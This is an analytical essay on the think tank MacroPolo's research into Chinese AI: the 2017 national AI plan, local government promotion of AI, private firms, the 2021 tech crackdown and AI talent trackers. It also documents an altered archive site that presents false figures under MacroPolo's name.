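# MacroPolo's studies of Chinese AI talent, local governments and private firms

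## What MacroPolo was and which texts are its own

MacroPolo was a think tank in Chicago that studied China's economy and technology from 2017 to 2025. It belonged to the Paulson Institute, a nonprofit founded by former US Treasury Secretary and Goldman Sachs chief executive Hank Paulson to strengthen US-China relations. Its work on artificial intelligence still appears regularly in the debate over whether the state or private companies drive Chinese AI.

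The Paulson Institute described itself as a non-partisan "think and do" tank in the China Development Research Foundation's *The Paulson Institute*, a profile for a March 2017 forum in Beijing. MacroPolo did the "think" part of that work. Evan Feigenbaum, the institute's vice chairman and a former State Department official, led the team that launched MacroPolo in 2017, according to the Paulson Institute's *2017 Annual Review* (2019). Its first products were about economics. ReformPedia covered Chinese policy reforms, and FDI Gateway covered Chinese investment in the United States. MacroPolo presented itself as a nonprofit writing for policymakers, businesses and market participants, with experts who also did some advisory work. That readership probably explains why it mostly published short essays and interactive graphics rather than journal articles.

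Four of its authors matter for the AI work. Damien Ma came from the political risk firm Eurasia Group and ran the think tank. His staff biography, MacroPolo's *Damien Ma*, lists him as its founder. Matt Sheehan wrote a 2018 essay on China's national AI plan and co-wrote the first Global AI Talent Tracker in 2020, a study of where leading AI researchers earned their degrees and worked. Joy Dantong Ma studied the growth of the Chinese research workforce. In MacroPolo (2019), she counted about 100 authors with undergraduate degrees from China at NeurIPS, a selective AI research conference, in 2009 and roughly ten times as many a decade later. Ishan Banerjee co-wrote a 2020 essay with Sheehan about how far American AI research depends on people from abroad.

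The think tank closed in 2025. In a farewell note above the archived introduction to MacroPolo's *China's AI Dream*, the team explained that the Paulson Institute would focus its research on supporting its own programs and that "no new work will be published henceforth on this site." Damien Ma went on to run Carnegie China, a research center of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which announced his appointment in *Damien Ma Joins Carnegie China as Director* (2025). That same month, Sheehan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), updated the data on the 675 researchers in the 2020 tracker. The talent research therefore continued after MacroPolo closed, but at Carnegie and under Carnegie's name.

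### What "driven by" can mean

The argument over what drives Chinese AI is confusing partly because "driven by" has at least four meanings. It can refer to who sets the goals, who pays, who builds the systems, or who trains the people who build them, and these may be different parties. Suppose the central government names a goal, a city pays for the work, a private firm writes the software, and the firm's engineers all studied at public universities. Two people could agree on all these facts, and one would call the result state-driven because of the goals and money while the other would call it private because of who wrote the code.

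Two recent accounts of Chinese technology mostly address different things, and both could be right even though they seem to conflict. A researcher at the Harvard Kennedy School, drawing on work with the political economist Meg Rithmire, describes central guidance passed down through local governments, state investors that move capital into firms building applications, and large manufacturers willing to put robots on the factory floor. This account of goals and money concerns the spread of AI through the physical economy, which the researcher explicitly separates from leadership in language models. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* uses DeepSeek as its leading example, a company whose model jolted the industry in January 2025 and whose team had studied entirely in China. It identifies the core of the competition as "not chips or subsidies" but the conditions that produce such people.

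Even the question about training does not separate the state's role from the market's. MacroPolo noted in 2019 that Beijing had deemed AI a "special discipline" in 2012, and that dozens of universities then rushed to open AI programs, which attracted thousands of students. An engineer who trained in one of those programs and now works at a private company is evidence for the role of both the state and the market.

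### The 2017 plan and the ChinAI project

Much of the argument that the state drives China's AI industry starts from the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, released in July 2017. The plan's aim of making China the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030 caught attention abroad. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, cited it as proof that China threatened to overtake the United States.

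Sheehan's essay for MacroPolo, *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018), divides the core of the plan into two parts. The part on strategic objectives runs to 530 words in English translation and sets three goals: globally advanced levels by 2020, some world-leading breakthroughs by 2025, and clear leadership by 2030. The part on tasks runs to 6,704 words and lists hundreds of theoretical advances and applications that the government would like to see developed, including maritime robots, swarm intelligence, brain-inspired chips and smart fisheries. Some entries specify how accurate a system should be. The State Council also set a target of 1 trillion yuan (about $160 billion at the time) for the AI industry and ten times that for related industries.

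The plan doesn't set out much of a method. Rogier Creemers, who helped translate it, compared it to a list for Santa, with little indication of how to achieve any of the items beyond spending money on them. Sheehan called it a "wish list" that local officials would promote and private firms would largely fulfil. The plan gives a firm answer to the first of the four questions but is weak evidence on the other three. Its 2030 goal is not enough to prove that the state builds Chinese AI, though some people quote it as proof.

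ChinAI, a set of interactive pages that MacroPolo published in 2018, took a wider view. It treated AI as a technology with thousands of uses and examined what a country needs to create and deploy it at scale. MacroPolo named four building blocks (data, talent, companies and the government plan) and explained them by analogy with a rocket. Data is the fuel, and the researchers and engineers are the rocket scientists. Companies gather the fuel, employ the scientists and sell the rockets. The government plan is the environment in which the companies act, including subsidies, launch rules and building codes.

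For each block the team gave a mixed assessment. China's data was deep on each user but less diverse. Alliances and rivalries among the technology giants and the main investors were shaping a startup boom. The national plan had set off a burst of local activity in applications, but it was unclear whether it could produce research breakthroughs. On talent, MacroPolo's *The Talent* counted the researchers at Chinese institutions whose papers were chosen for oral presentation at NeurIPS (then called NIPS), an honor that went to about 1 percent of submissions, and found few. But people with undergraduate degrees from China made up a significant portion of the top teams, and many of them worked at labs outside China. MacroPolo kept this distinction between where researchers come from and where they work in all its later talent research.

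MacroPolo's team knew that four blocks were not enough, and in *What's Next* it promised a fifth, on semiconductors. China depended heavily on American manufacturers for these, as a brief US ban on sales to the telecom equipment maker ZTE had just shown in early 2018. The team also planned to look at surveillance and at Chinese opinion on whether advanced AI might escape human control.

The blocks only roughly match the four meanings of "driven by". The plan corresponds to goals, companies to building, and talent to training. Money has no block of its own, since subsidies fall under the plan and investors under companies. A page that now carries Sheehan's name breaks down who pays for Chinese AI, but the figures are not his.

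### The altered archive

MacroPolo's former archive address, archivemacropolo.org, now holds both original and new text. Copies whose address has the form "?p=number" are the originals, including the ChinAI pages and the farewell note. Other pages carry new text, often under the titles, dates and authors' names of MacroPolo's own work.

The essay on the AI plan is the easiest case to check. The altered page, *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works*, has Sheehan's name, the date February 12, 2018, and a line at the foot crediting MacroPolo and the Paulson Institute. But it also contains patent shares for 2023, citation figures from NeurIPS 2024 and a passage on China's 2023 rules for generative AI, all of which are later than that date. Sheehan's original begins by contrasting the AI plan with China's high-speed railways, which central officials designed and state-owned firms largely built,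 and then develops the idea of the wish list. The altered version leaves out both the railways and the wish list, and has a long passage on AI-generated content and how hard it is to detect.

The breakdown of spending is also new. The page lists 2023 estimates of about $15 billion from the central government, $45 billion from provinces and cities, $30 billion from state-owned enterprises and $60 billion from the private sector. The state's share would then be 60 percent, which would help settle who pays if the numbers were reliable. But their only stated basis is a general reference to budget documents, company filings and state media. The page also cites a "2022 study" in which 40 percent of the designated AI enterprises in a coastal province had no AI product, but names neither the study nor the province. Neither the breakdown nor the 40 percent figure should count as evidence, and certainly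 not as MacroPolo's.

The talent figures have done more damage. The site presents a "Version 3.0" of *The Global AI Talent Tracker* with 4,622 researchers, 38 percent of whom studied in China. Of that group, 72 percent supposedly work in the United States and only 11 percent in China. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026), by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, puts the share of Chinese-educated researchers who work in China at 57 percent in 2022 and 69 percent in 2025. Ma and Yang also call their edition "v3.0", so a reader can't tell from the version number alone which study someone is citing.

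The false tracker's figures are also inconsistent and implausible. In one place, its 4,622 people are those who published at NeurIPS 2024. In another, they are all the authors at three conferences, which by the page's own count accepted 9,087 papers. That would be about one author for every two papers, whereas NeurIPS 2025 had 25,677 authors on 5,823 papers, more than four per paper. The count is also implausibly low if the sample covers only NeurIPS 2024, because its 3,587 papers would then have had about 1.3 authors each. The stated method also excludes authors who work purely in industry "where possible", which is odd for a successor to a study that ranked Google first among institutions in 2022.

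Figures on the site's other pages conflict with the tracker and with each other. The home page, *Mapping AI's Global Landscape*, gives the share of top researchers who trained in China as 47 percent, while the *AI Talent* page gives 29 percent. Both are real figures from MacroPolo's second tracker, which Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition* reported as the shares for 2022 and 2019. The meaning of the 72 percent figure also changes. On the tracker page, it is the share of all Chinese-educated researchers who work in the United States. In *China's AI Talent Base Is Growing* (2024), a rewritten version of the 2019 study with a new date, it is the share of those who leave China. If 11 percent stay, the second definition means that only about 64 percent of the whole group work in the United States.

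A fourth page, *America's Big Lead in AI Research Is Built on Importing Researchers*, is still dated June 9, 2020 but analyzes papers from NeurIPS 2024. It adds that 80 percent of researchers who studied in India are now in the United States. The byline is also wrong, because it lists Joy Dantong Ma, Sheehan and Remco Zwetsloot but omits Banerjee, who wrote the original with Sheehan.

The site gives two conflicting descriptions of itself. The "About MacroPolo Archive" page describes a project to preserve existing research, while the home page describes an "independent research platform" that continues to produce analysis, which the farewell note had ruled out.

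At least one policy paper has already relied on the false tracker. Maeve Myers's *Identification and Development of AI Talent in the United States* (July 2026) uses the sample of 4,622 and the 38, 72 and 11 percent figures in its section on international talent. Myers cites the altered page in three notes, each with an access date of July 15, 2026, so the false version was online by then. The paper further alters the 72 percent figure by narrowing it from American institutions of any kind to American institutions of higher education.

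Myers also supports the paper's main proposal, a separate immigration route for AI workers, with data from the White House Council of Economic Advisers. According to these data, international students earned more than half of the AI-related master's degrees and nearly 60 percent of the AI-related doctorates at American universities over the past decade. But Myers compares the 11 percent with an American retention rate of nearly 80 percent and wrongly concludes that China has trouble keeping its researchers, most of whom stay.

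## Local officials as promoters, private firms as builders

Sheehan's original essay for MacroPolo starts with China's high-speed railways. In about ten years, the central government spent around $360 billion on 13,670 miles of high-speed track, more than the rest of the world had combined. Sheehan thought people tended to mistake the 2017 AI plan for another such project because it also began with an ambitious target set in Beijing. State-owned firms had built most of the railways, whereas most of the energy in AI was in private technology companies and, to a lesser extent, universities.

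### How the wish list works

The difference comes partly from the technology. A rail network is a single product, while AI is a field of methods with uses in hundreds of industries, and Sheehan considered central planning "too blunt of a tool" for it. The plan's few objectives were too abstract to guide a mayor or governor. Its long list of tasks was more useful because it named things a city could buy, subsidize or host, and officials could choose among them. If enough officials delivered something from the list, the results might add up to the national goal.

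Officials had a reason to take part because the Communist Party evaluates and promotes them. The exact criteria are not public, but Sheehan argued that the State Council's endorsement had made AI a new way for an ambitious official to stand out. This is the least documented step in the argument, because the essay has no data on which officials won promotion and Sheehan mostly reasons from what a sensible mayor would do.

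Officials promoted AI mainly through subsidies, public procurement and demonstration projects. An economic development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) into a venture capital fund for AI and offered each firm that set up there 5 million yuan ($794,000) in research subsidies. Police in Beijing's Changping district spent 2.75 million yuan ($437,000) on software that tracks people through security cameras. Sheehan also cited self-driving cars from Baidu's Apollo project in the new city of Xiong'an and a center for medical and marine AI at a university in Shandong.

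The Nanjing fund is about 2,900 times as large as the Changping purchase, but the purchase is easier to interpret because the police paid a company for a product. A fund helps companies only once it has invested in them, and the essay doesn't give the share of the 8 billion yuan that the Nanjing fund had invested.

Sheehan wrote that thousands of such projects, worth tens of billions of dollars, would give private firms customers and data for training their algorithms, leading to new startups and more research money. In ChinAI, MacroPolo described Alibaba's "City Brain" as an example of how public data could help. The system uses footage from surveillance cameras to manage traffic and route emergency vehicles in Hangzhou. The same page also linked facial recognition to the mass surveillance and detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

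Later research supports the claim about money better than the claim about data. Cheng (2025), a study of the state's roles as investor, regulator and customer in Chinese AI, found that local governments mainly use financial support rather than commands to align AI firms with central objectives. But it found that legal and institutional restrictions limit the sharing of government data, and that firms often have reasons to prefer data from other sources.

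Sheehan conceded that the drive for Chinese AI chips was much more top-down, as were the military directives. He also acknowledged that the science ministry had named a "national team" of four leading AI companies, though he thought this mostly recognized the position they already held. Waste and corruption would probably cost tens of billions of dollars, he wrote, but Beijing accepted this because it expected a far larger economic gain. The consulting firm PwC had estimated that gain at $7 trillion by 2030.

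The approach also suited the plan's economic goals better than its scientific ones. Subsidies and purchases can speed up the spread of a technology that already works, but nobody knows how to produce a fundamental breakthrough with them. Sheehan's example was deep learning, the method behind modern AI, which came from a few researchers in a neglected area of the field. One of them, Geoffrey Hinton, had moved to Canada partly in protest at US military funding of AI research.

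### The map of local projects and the AI zones

ChinAI presented the same argument as an interactive map. MacroPolo's *The Plan* sorted selected local projects into four categories: subsidies, surveillance, infrastructure adaptation and education. It counted mayors, university presidents and provincial transport chiefs as local officials. Their projects had so far mostly promoted applications rather than fundamental research. MacroPolo expected some projects to fail and others to distort markets, and noted that many were expanding the surveillance state.

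The map is useful as a set of illustrations but not as a survey. Its makers chose the projects, so the number of dots in a category can't show how common such projects were. The categories also overlap, since surveillance is a project's purpose and a subsidy is a way to fund it.

MacroPolo covers AI zones only through examples, such as the one in Nanjing. The national program of AI pilot zones came later, in 2019, when the Ministry of Science and Technology began selecting cities for technology demonstrations, policy trials and social experiments. The ministry created seven zones in 2019 and four more in March 2020, and planned about 20 by 2023, according to *China Creates National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zones* (2020), a summary by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Xinhua's *17 AI pilot zones built in China* (2021) reported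 17 zones by December 2021.

Cities apply to host these zones, and the ministry chooses among them. The ministry's guidelines, which CSET translated, reserve the zones for cities that already have strong AI infrastructure, such as top universities, national laboratories and leading technology companies. This makes a zone's effect hard to measure, because its success may just reflect the strengths that got the city chosen.

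Xiamen, a city in the southeast, has more recently published its own wish list of over 100 uses of AI for the city and its districts. The document, also translated by CSET, gives contact details for each, presumably so that companies can offer to build them. Most of the uses are mundane, such as catching errors in paperwork, but several are for surveillance, mainly at the district level.

### The case for central planning

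Some analysts read the 2017 plan in nearly the opposite way. Lorand Laskai, in *Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2017), written for the Council on Foreign Relations a month after the plan's release, called its method "old-school centrally guided economic development." Laskai and Sheehan both used the computer scientist Andrew Ng's comparison of AI to electricity, but drew different lessons. For Sheehan, it meant that AI had too many uses for any central planner to direct them all. Laskai argued, in effect, that electrification had taken decades and considerable state resources even in the United States, so AI would need a concerted push too. A central government could fund more ambitious projects, press companies in every sector to adopt AI, and reorient education toward it.

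Laskai also conceded that the plan had few concrete steps, that many provinces and ministries already had AI policies, and that private companies were perhaps already leading the way. Zeng (2020) quotes two less cautious accounts in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*. Jaqueline Ives and Anna Holzmann wrote in 2018 of a "top-down approach" that mobilized capital and labor toward a specific target even at the risk of waste. According to a 2019 report for the US Congress, most analysts saw a "unified, whole-of-government effort" that gave China an advantage.

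Local activity alone does not refute this view, because Beijing can direct officials by controlling their careers. The party's Organization Department manages appointments and promotions at every level of government. A mayor who picks a project from the State Council's list is competing with other mayors but also doing what the top leadership asked. On this reading, the list is a form of central planning that leaves the details to officials whom the center can reward or punish.

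The central-planning view best fits the most expensive parts of the industry. Jeffrey Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China’s AI Dream*, reported that a national semiconductor fund had already raised more than $20 billion and that the science ministry had announced a project to develop AI chips with 20 times the performance and energy efficiency of a leading Nvidia chip. In 2022, the central planning agency launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a program that sends computing work from rich coastal cities to data centers in western provinces with cheap energy. Kong and Li (2026), in *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”*, describe such infrastructure and domestic chip design as the foundation of China's whole AI sector.

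Sheehan had predicted that local efforts would dwarf the top-down parts of the plan. That prediction looks less certain now, because large language models need far more computing power than the camera software and smart-city systems of 2018.

Central priorities can also restrict private firms. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how authorities in Zhejiang province reportedly began to screen DeepSeek's potential investors and told headhunters to stop recruiting from the company. Some employees reportedly had to hand in their passports. The provincial government had strong reason to promote its most famous AI company, but it was now also guarding it, at a time when Beijing increasingly saw AI as a matter of national security.

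### Local plans before and after 2017

Ding's 2018 report came out a month after Sheehan's essay and reached a similar conclusion. It listed the belief that China's approach is "top-down and monolithic" as one of four myths. Ministries, companies, laboratories and local governments were pursuing their own interests, and even the central agencies were competing for control of AI policy. The office that the science ministry set up to carry out the plan soon involved 15 agencies.

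Ding expanded on the role of local governments in an essay for *The AI Powered State* (2020), a collection from the British innovation foundation Nesta. The essay opens by quoting Sheehan on the tendency to see AI as another centrally planned engineering feat. Local governments' share of China's public spending on science and technology rose from 48 percent in 2007–2011 to 59 percent in 2015–2016. More than 20 provinces had issued AI policies by the end of 2018, and some cities had started before the national plan.

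One of these cities was Hangzhou. Its AI Town, a business park meant to connect Alibaba, Zhejiang University, local businesses and graduates returning from abroad, opened eleven days before the State Council released the plan. The town's accounts for 2019 list 43 million yuan of support for 123 projects, or about 350,000 yuan each. Ding welcomed such a detailed record of money actually paid out, but worried about how much of it involved Alibaba, which was already one of the country's largest private firms. Alibaba's cloud business supplied 25 of the 27 projects that received cloud subsidies, and an Alibaba subsidiary received the largest grants for both research and office costs.

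Hefei, the capital of Anhui province, specialized in speech recognition around the company iFlytek. By January 2019 its "China Speech Valley" park had more than 300 companies, but the city had produced only 20 AI startups since 2013, about 2 percent of Beijing's total. Hefei is a weaker example of local initiative because the park began with a 2012 agreement between the province and a central ministry.

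Zeng, who cites Sheehan's "wish list", concludes that the national plan mostly recognized what the provinces were already doing. Fourteen provinces had announced 20 AI plans in 2015 and 2016, and many of their plans after 2017 continued the old ones under a new label, partly to attract central money. This supports Sheehan's view of who does the work but weakens the claim that the national plan started that work. The plan may have mainly redirected and enlarged local efforts.

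The provinces' targets suggest that some of the enthusiasm was for show. The State Council wanted a core AI industry worth 150 billion yuan by 2020. Ding added up the local targets and got 429 billion, while Zeng got 344 billion from just 11 provinces. One widely cited estimate put the actual industry at 57 billion yuan in 2019. Ding also warned about Tianjin's $15 billion AI fund, which American commentators had compared with annual US government spending on AI research. The announced sum was not annual, not focused on research and not money actually spent. The same caution applies to Sheehan's figure for Nanjing.

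Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh studied AI policies more systematically in *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2024), collecting 580 provincial documents from 2017 to 2022. They found that the central plan mentions competition or competitiveness 14 times and national security 8 times, while the provinces' new AI plans together mention international competition 11 times and national security 4 times. Provinces wrote mainly about economic growth and industrial applications, and worried more about competition with other provinces than with the United States. This agrees with ChinAI's observation about local projects, but is based on a much larger and less selective set of documents.

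Khanal and colleagues also found that politically and economically powerful provinces tended to adopt AI policies faster and adapt them more to local conditions. They measured political power with a MacroPolo index based on where members of the party's Central Committee were born, studied or worked. Seven provinces and regions still had no equivalent of the national plan by May 2023, so the incentive to join in evidently varied.

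### Evidence from industrial policy in general

Two large studies from 2025 help test Sheehan's argument, although both cover far more than AI and neither reports separate results for it. Economists Hanming Fang, Ming Li and Guangli Lu used language models to classify 768,000 industrial policy documents from 2000 to 2022. Provinces issued 45 percent of them, cities 39 percent and the central government 13 percent, according to *Mapping Two Decades of China’s Industrial Policies*, a summary by SCCEI, a research center at Stanford. Subsidies appear in 48 percent of the cities' policies but only 25 percent of the central ones, which focus more on regulation and market access.

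That division of labor is close to Sheehan's, but a count of documents is limited evidence of who is in charge, because the 2017 plan and a small city's notice about office rents would each count once. Fang and colleagues also found that cities often follow the priorities of higher governments, especially their own province, and that this influence has grown much stronger since 2013. It is strongest in poorer cities and where more officials compete for the same promotions. Competition for promotion, which Sheehan saw as a source of local initiative, can therefore also make officials more obedient.

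The study's results on policy tools give less support to Sheehan's mechanism. Subsidies, cheap land and labor support brought new firms into an industry, but public procurement had little effect on entry or even reduced it, probably because it favored established companies. Policies that encouraged broad entry also tended to be associated with lower productivity, while research support, equity investment and industrial clusters raised it. If AI resembles other industries, purchases like Changping's would have done little to create startups, but a fund and research subsidies like Nanjing's could have made firms more productive. In cities that copied earlier adopters, the supported firms had lower revenues, profits and productivity.

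Luo, Wang and Yang (2025), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, traced the origins of 115,679 policies of all kinds between 2004 and 2020. Of the policies that local governments carried out, 82 percent had begun as local initiatives, and about three-quarters of those spread without explicit action by the center. But the share of top-down policies rose by 40 percent after 2013, probably because the party changed what it rewarded. Before 2013, officials who invented policies were more likely to be promoted, while afterwards the advantage went to those who most actively carried out central policies.

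This is the best available evidence for the promotion incentive that Sheehan could only infer, but it also indicates that the incentive had narrowed by 2017. Ambitious officials could still choose which items on Beijing's wish list to pursue, but the rewards for inventing policies that were not on it had largely gone.

Luo and colleagues also estimated that industrial policies with central involvement fitted local supply chains and private firms' investment preferences less well, and did less to increase output, patents and exports. Decentralization has a drawback too, because officials avoid copying good ideas from rivals who would get the credit. By their rough calculation, the losses from centralization outweighed the gains. However, they measure success mostly by local economic growth and only touch on national security, one of Beijing's main reasons for wanting its own chips and models.

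### Competition between provinces since 2023

American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* (2026) describes how stronger central direction and fierce local competition work together in AI. A national AI fund of 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) usually requires provinces to commit their own money before drawing on it. The central planning agency began to encourage vouchers for computing power in December 2023, and cities now try to outbid each other with them. The vouchers typically cover 30 to 60 percent of the cost of renting computing power to train a model. A standard voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000, but Hangzhou has offered up to $1.1 million. Beijing's city government pays 40 percent of the cost if the computing power is Chinese-made and 30 percent if it is foreign, so its local subsidy also supports the national goal of self-reliance in chips.

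The essay is less clear about how provinces come to specialize. It first says that central planning turned western provinces such as Guizhou into data center hosts, but later argues that they took on this role without instructions from Beijing, because of their cheap power and mild climate. Planning and local conditions probably both mattered, since the national program put its computing hubs where conditions were already favorable.

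A 2026 craze for OpenClaw, an AI agent that can operate a user's device, caused a similar split between levels of government. Local governments planned startup grants and subsidized offices for companies working with it, while national regulators warned about privacy breaches and financial losses, as Domino Theory's *OpenClaw and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China* reported.

Sheehan's later work still uses much of the 2018 argument. Singer and Sheehan called "AI+", the national campaign to bring AI into the rest of the economy, a "policy meme" that signaled what the leadership wanted without assigning tasks to ministries. They compared the rush by local governments and state-owned firms to adopt DeepSeek's models with the aftermath of the 2017 plan. This time, venture capital for Chinese AI startups had fallen by almost half in a year, so the state mattered more as a customer.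 A month after their paper, the State Council gave AI+ firmer targets, including 70 percent adoption in six key areas by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, but still left much of the method to others.

In July 2025, Xi Jinping questioned whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. His complaint fits the wish-list account better than the idea of a detailed master plan, because Beijing had made AI a national priority and too many provinces had chosen to pursue it.

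## Private technology companies and the 2021 crackdown

Sheehan expected private firms to fulfil most of the wish list. *The Companies*, a database on MacroPolo's ChinAI, profiles 34 of the leading candidates as they stood in late 2018: eight "tech giants", including Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, and 26 startups. State-owned enterprises still dominated many of China's traditional industries, but the database describes AI as a "vibrant mix" of private giants, startups and venture capital investors, "both private and state-backed."

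Some of the companies MacroPolo profiled are hard to classify as private or state. Two brothers founded the chip designer Cambricon at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research institution, before it became a separate company. In 2018 it licensed its designs to Huawei for smartphones. SenseTime, which makes software for recognizing faces and objects, grew out of a university team in Hong Kong and took on private investors, but MacroPolo said it had "a major role in the expansion of the Chinese surveillance state." CloudWalk and YiTU sold similar software to banks and police.

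Cambricon is linked to the state through its origin and SenseTime through its customers. The labels "giant" and "startup" don't show these links, and the profiles don't give the state's share of a firm's stock or sales. The database is good evidence that companies outside the state sector build most Chinese AI products, but not that those companies are independent of the state.

### What the crackdown study counted

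In November 2020, regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, at the last minute. Over the next year they fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices, investigated the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in the United States, and destroyed much of the for-profit tutoring industry.

In MacroPolo's *Is There a Method Behind China's Tech Crackdown Madness?* (2021), Ruihan Huang and Joshua Henderson looked for a pattern in the crackdown. They took the 238 technology firms on the Hurun list of China's 500 most valuable private companies and classed each as "bits" (software) or "atoms" (hardware) by its main business line or largest source of revenue. They counted a fine, forced restructuring, regulatory mandate or ban during the past year as an "official reprimand." By this definition, regulators had reprimanded 62 firms, about a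 quarter of the sample.

Of those 62 firms, 59 were bits firms. The study's first chart has the title "95% of 'Bit' Companies Reprimanded", which is a mistake. Bits firms made up 95 percent of the reprimanded firms, but the sample had 93 bits firms in all, so regulators reprimanded 63 percent of them. The title of the next chart makes the same mistake with platform companies, whose main business is an online service linking many users, sellers or workers. It puts the share reprimanded at 93 percent, which is really the platforms' share of the 59 reprimanded bits firms. The study's totals give the following rates:

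| Type of firm | In the sample | With a reprimand | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform companies | 75 | 55 | 73% |
| Other bits firms | 18 | 4 | 22% |
| All bits firms | 93 | 59 | 63% |
| Atoms firms | 145 | 3 | 2% |
| All technology firms | 238 | 62 | 26% |

In the corrected figures, regulators still reprimanded bits firms at about 30 times the rate of atoms firms. Being a platform also mattered a lot among bits firms, although the comparison group of 18 is small. Size mattered too, as the reprimand rate for bits firms was 72 percentage points lower among the 100 least valuable companies on the list than among the top 100.

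The count can't show whether regulators treated private companies more harshly than state-owned ones, because the Hurun list covers only private companies. A small fine also counts the same as a forced restructuring. TechNode, a news site tracking the crackdown in June 2021, calculated that Alibaba's record fine equaled about a week and a half of its revenue. Ant paid no fine but had to accept a restructuring that Fidelity expected to cut its value by about $150 billion, roughly half of what it was worth before the failed listing. A count of official actions would also miss the pressure on Tencent and JD.com, which were preparing similar changes to their financial businesses without any public investigation.

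The study also didn't measure subsidies. *China Tech Crackdown*, a short page at MacroPolo's former archive address, is one of the altered texts. It attributes to the think tank the claim that chips and other "hard tech" received "massive subsidies", but that claim isn't in the original, and the page has none of the study's data.

### Public anger at the platforms

In MacroPolo's *China's Tech Pivot (Part I)*, AJ Cortese argued that domestic support for action against the platforms had been building long before 2021. The consumer internet had ranked second to the services industry in consumer complaints since 2015, over problems ranging from false advertising to mishandled data. Merchants objected to contracts that forced them to sell on a single platform or pay much higher commissions. Delivery workers complained of low pay, dangerous conditions and harsh penalties, and one set himself on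 fire over a wage dispute.

Cortese thought much of this came from a saturated market. The internet giants had spent heavily to win users, and once growth slowed, they tried to raise their margins by squeezing merchants, customers and workers.

The complaint ranking is weaker evidence than the individual cases, because an industry with hundreds of millions of users will attract many complaints even if it treats most of them well. It also comes from the government-backed China Consumers Association. In January 2021 the association accused technology companies of using data to "bully" consumers and called for more regulation, according to Fortune (2021). A month earlier, a hashtag about the food delivery company Meituan allegedly charging some customers double had drawn over 580 million views on the social network Weibo, where one user asked where the regulators were.

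The government also tried to increase the anger. Fair (2021), in testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, described an analysis of 250 million Chinese social media posts from around the time of the Didi investigation. The analysis found that the government had manipulated social media to turn the public against the company and promote central control of data. Posts about Didi from July 2021 are therefore poor evidence of what people thought, but the manipulation doesn't account for complaints made years earlier.

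### Two ways to read the pattern

One interpretation is that Beijing was steering private capital. If online platforms become risky and hardware stays safe, investors should move their money to hardware without being ordered to. Bert Hofman made this argument in *China's crackdown aims to reorient its tech sector* (2021), and warned that the effort could undermine the entrepreneurial energy that made the sector dynamic. Huang and Henderson leaned toward this interpretation. They noted that almost all the "pillar industries" in China's five-year plan for 2021 to 2025, such as electric vehicles and biotech, were "atoms", or physical technologies, and that Cambricon and the carmaker Xpeng had escaped the crackdown. They suggested that investors treat industrial technology and platforms as separate asset classes, with AI spanning both.

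The other interpretation is that the state was correcting companies it still relied on to innovate. Huang and Henderson also give evidence for this. China had merged three agencies into a stronger market regulator in 2018, and in February 2021 that regulator issued guidelines against monopolistic behavior by platforms. More than half of its job openings for 2022 were in its antimonopoly bureau. TechNode similarly found that regulators cared more about compliance than punishment, and expected the giants to survive.

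The reprimand rates fit correction somewhat better, because the government spared most bits firms that were not platforms. An antitrust regulator would have reason to spare them, since market power is greatest among large platforms, while a government that wanted capital to leave software in general would have little. But the two motives can coexist, and a state that wanted more chips and fewer shopping apps would also have started with the largest platforms.

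Cortese offered more direct evidence of steering. State-backed funds concentrated their 2021 investments on the real economy, and the vast majority of companies that listed on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology firms, were in atoms sectors. The industry ministry had approved 4,762 specialized companies as "Little Giants", a label meant to attract investors, and 356 of them had listed on mainland exchanges. This is good evidence of what the state wanted but weaker evidence that the crackdown moved private money, since state funds follow state priorities anyway and a saturated consumer internet would have lost investors without any reprimands.

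Neither interpretation explains why the campaign was so abrupt. In *Agility Over Stability* (2021), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang traced this to a system that centralizes power in leaders who chronically lack information, so that enforcement swings between very lax and very harsh. Huang and Henderson argued that Beijing had been preparing to act for some time, and did so when the recovery from the pandemic meant the economy could absorb the shock.

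They also thought the crackdown had probably ended by October 2021, which was too early. The party's Politburo did not promise to support platform companies until April 2022, and many analysts took that statement as the end of the campaign, according to Taipei Times (2022). Goldman Sachs estimated that the crackdown had by then cost technology companies as much as $2 trillion in market value.

### From crackdown to catch-up

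Singer and Sheehan, in their 2025 history of Chinese AI policy for the Carnegie Endowment, describe the crackdown as part of a longer cycle in which China's leaders loosen control and use technology to drive growth when they feel technologically vulnerable, then tighten control when they feel strong. From 2017 to early 2020 the state regulated AI very little, and China's share of global investment in AI startups rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017. By 2021 Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, the economy was growing at 8.4 percent, and many in the party believed that China had largely caught up with the United States.

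On this account, the crackdown was also about information. State entities took board seats in some technology companies. In March 2022, a new regulation required recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see online, to promote "positive energy" and socialist values. Some of its requirements were too vague to enforce, but the regulation gave the internet regulator experience and a registration system that it later used for generative AI.

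ChatGPT's release in November 2022 convinced Chinese leaders that they had fallen behind, while growth was slowing sharply and new US export controls threatened the supply of advanced chips. In April 2023 the internet regulator still proposed that generative AI companies guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data and outputs, a requirement that was effectively impossible to meet. Scholars objected in public, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the final rules in July were much softer. The number of generative AI services filed with the regulator rose from 64 in 2023 to 238 in 2024.

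This episode supports the view that the state relies on private firms to innovate. The technology that alarmed Beijing was software, and when China needed to catch up, the government relaxed its rules for the companies that could build it. Singer and Sheehan also caution that this freedom may depend on China being behind. Since DeepSeek's success restored official confidence, the government has required companies to label AI-generated content, restricted DeepSeek's staff and screened its investors.

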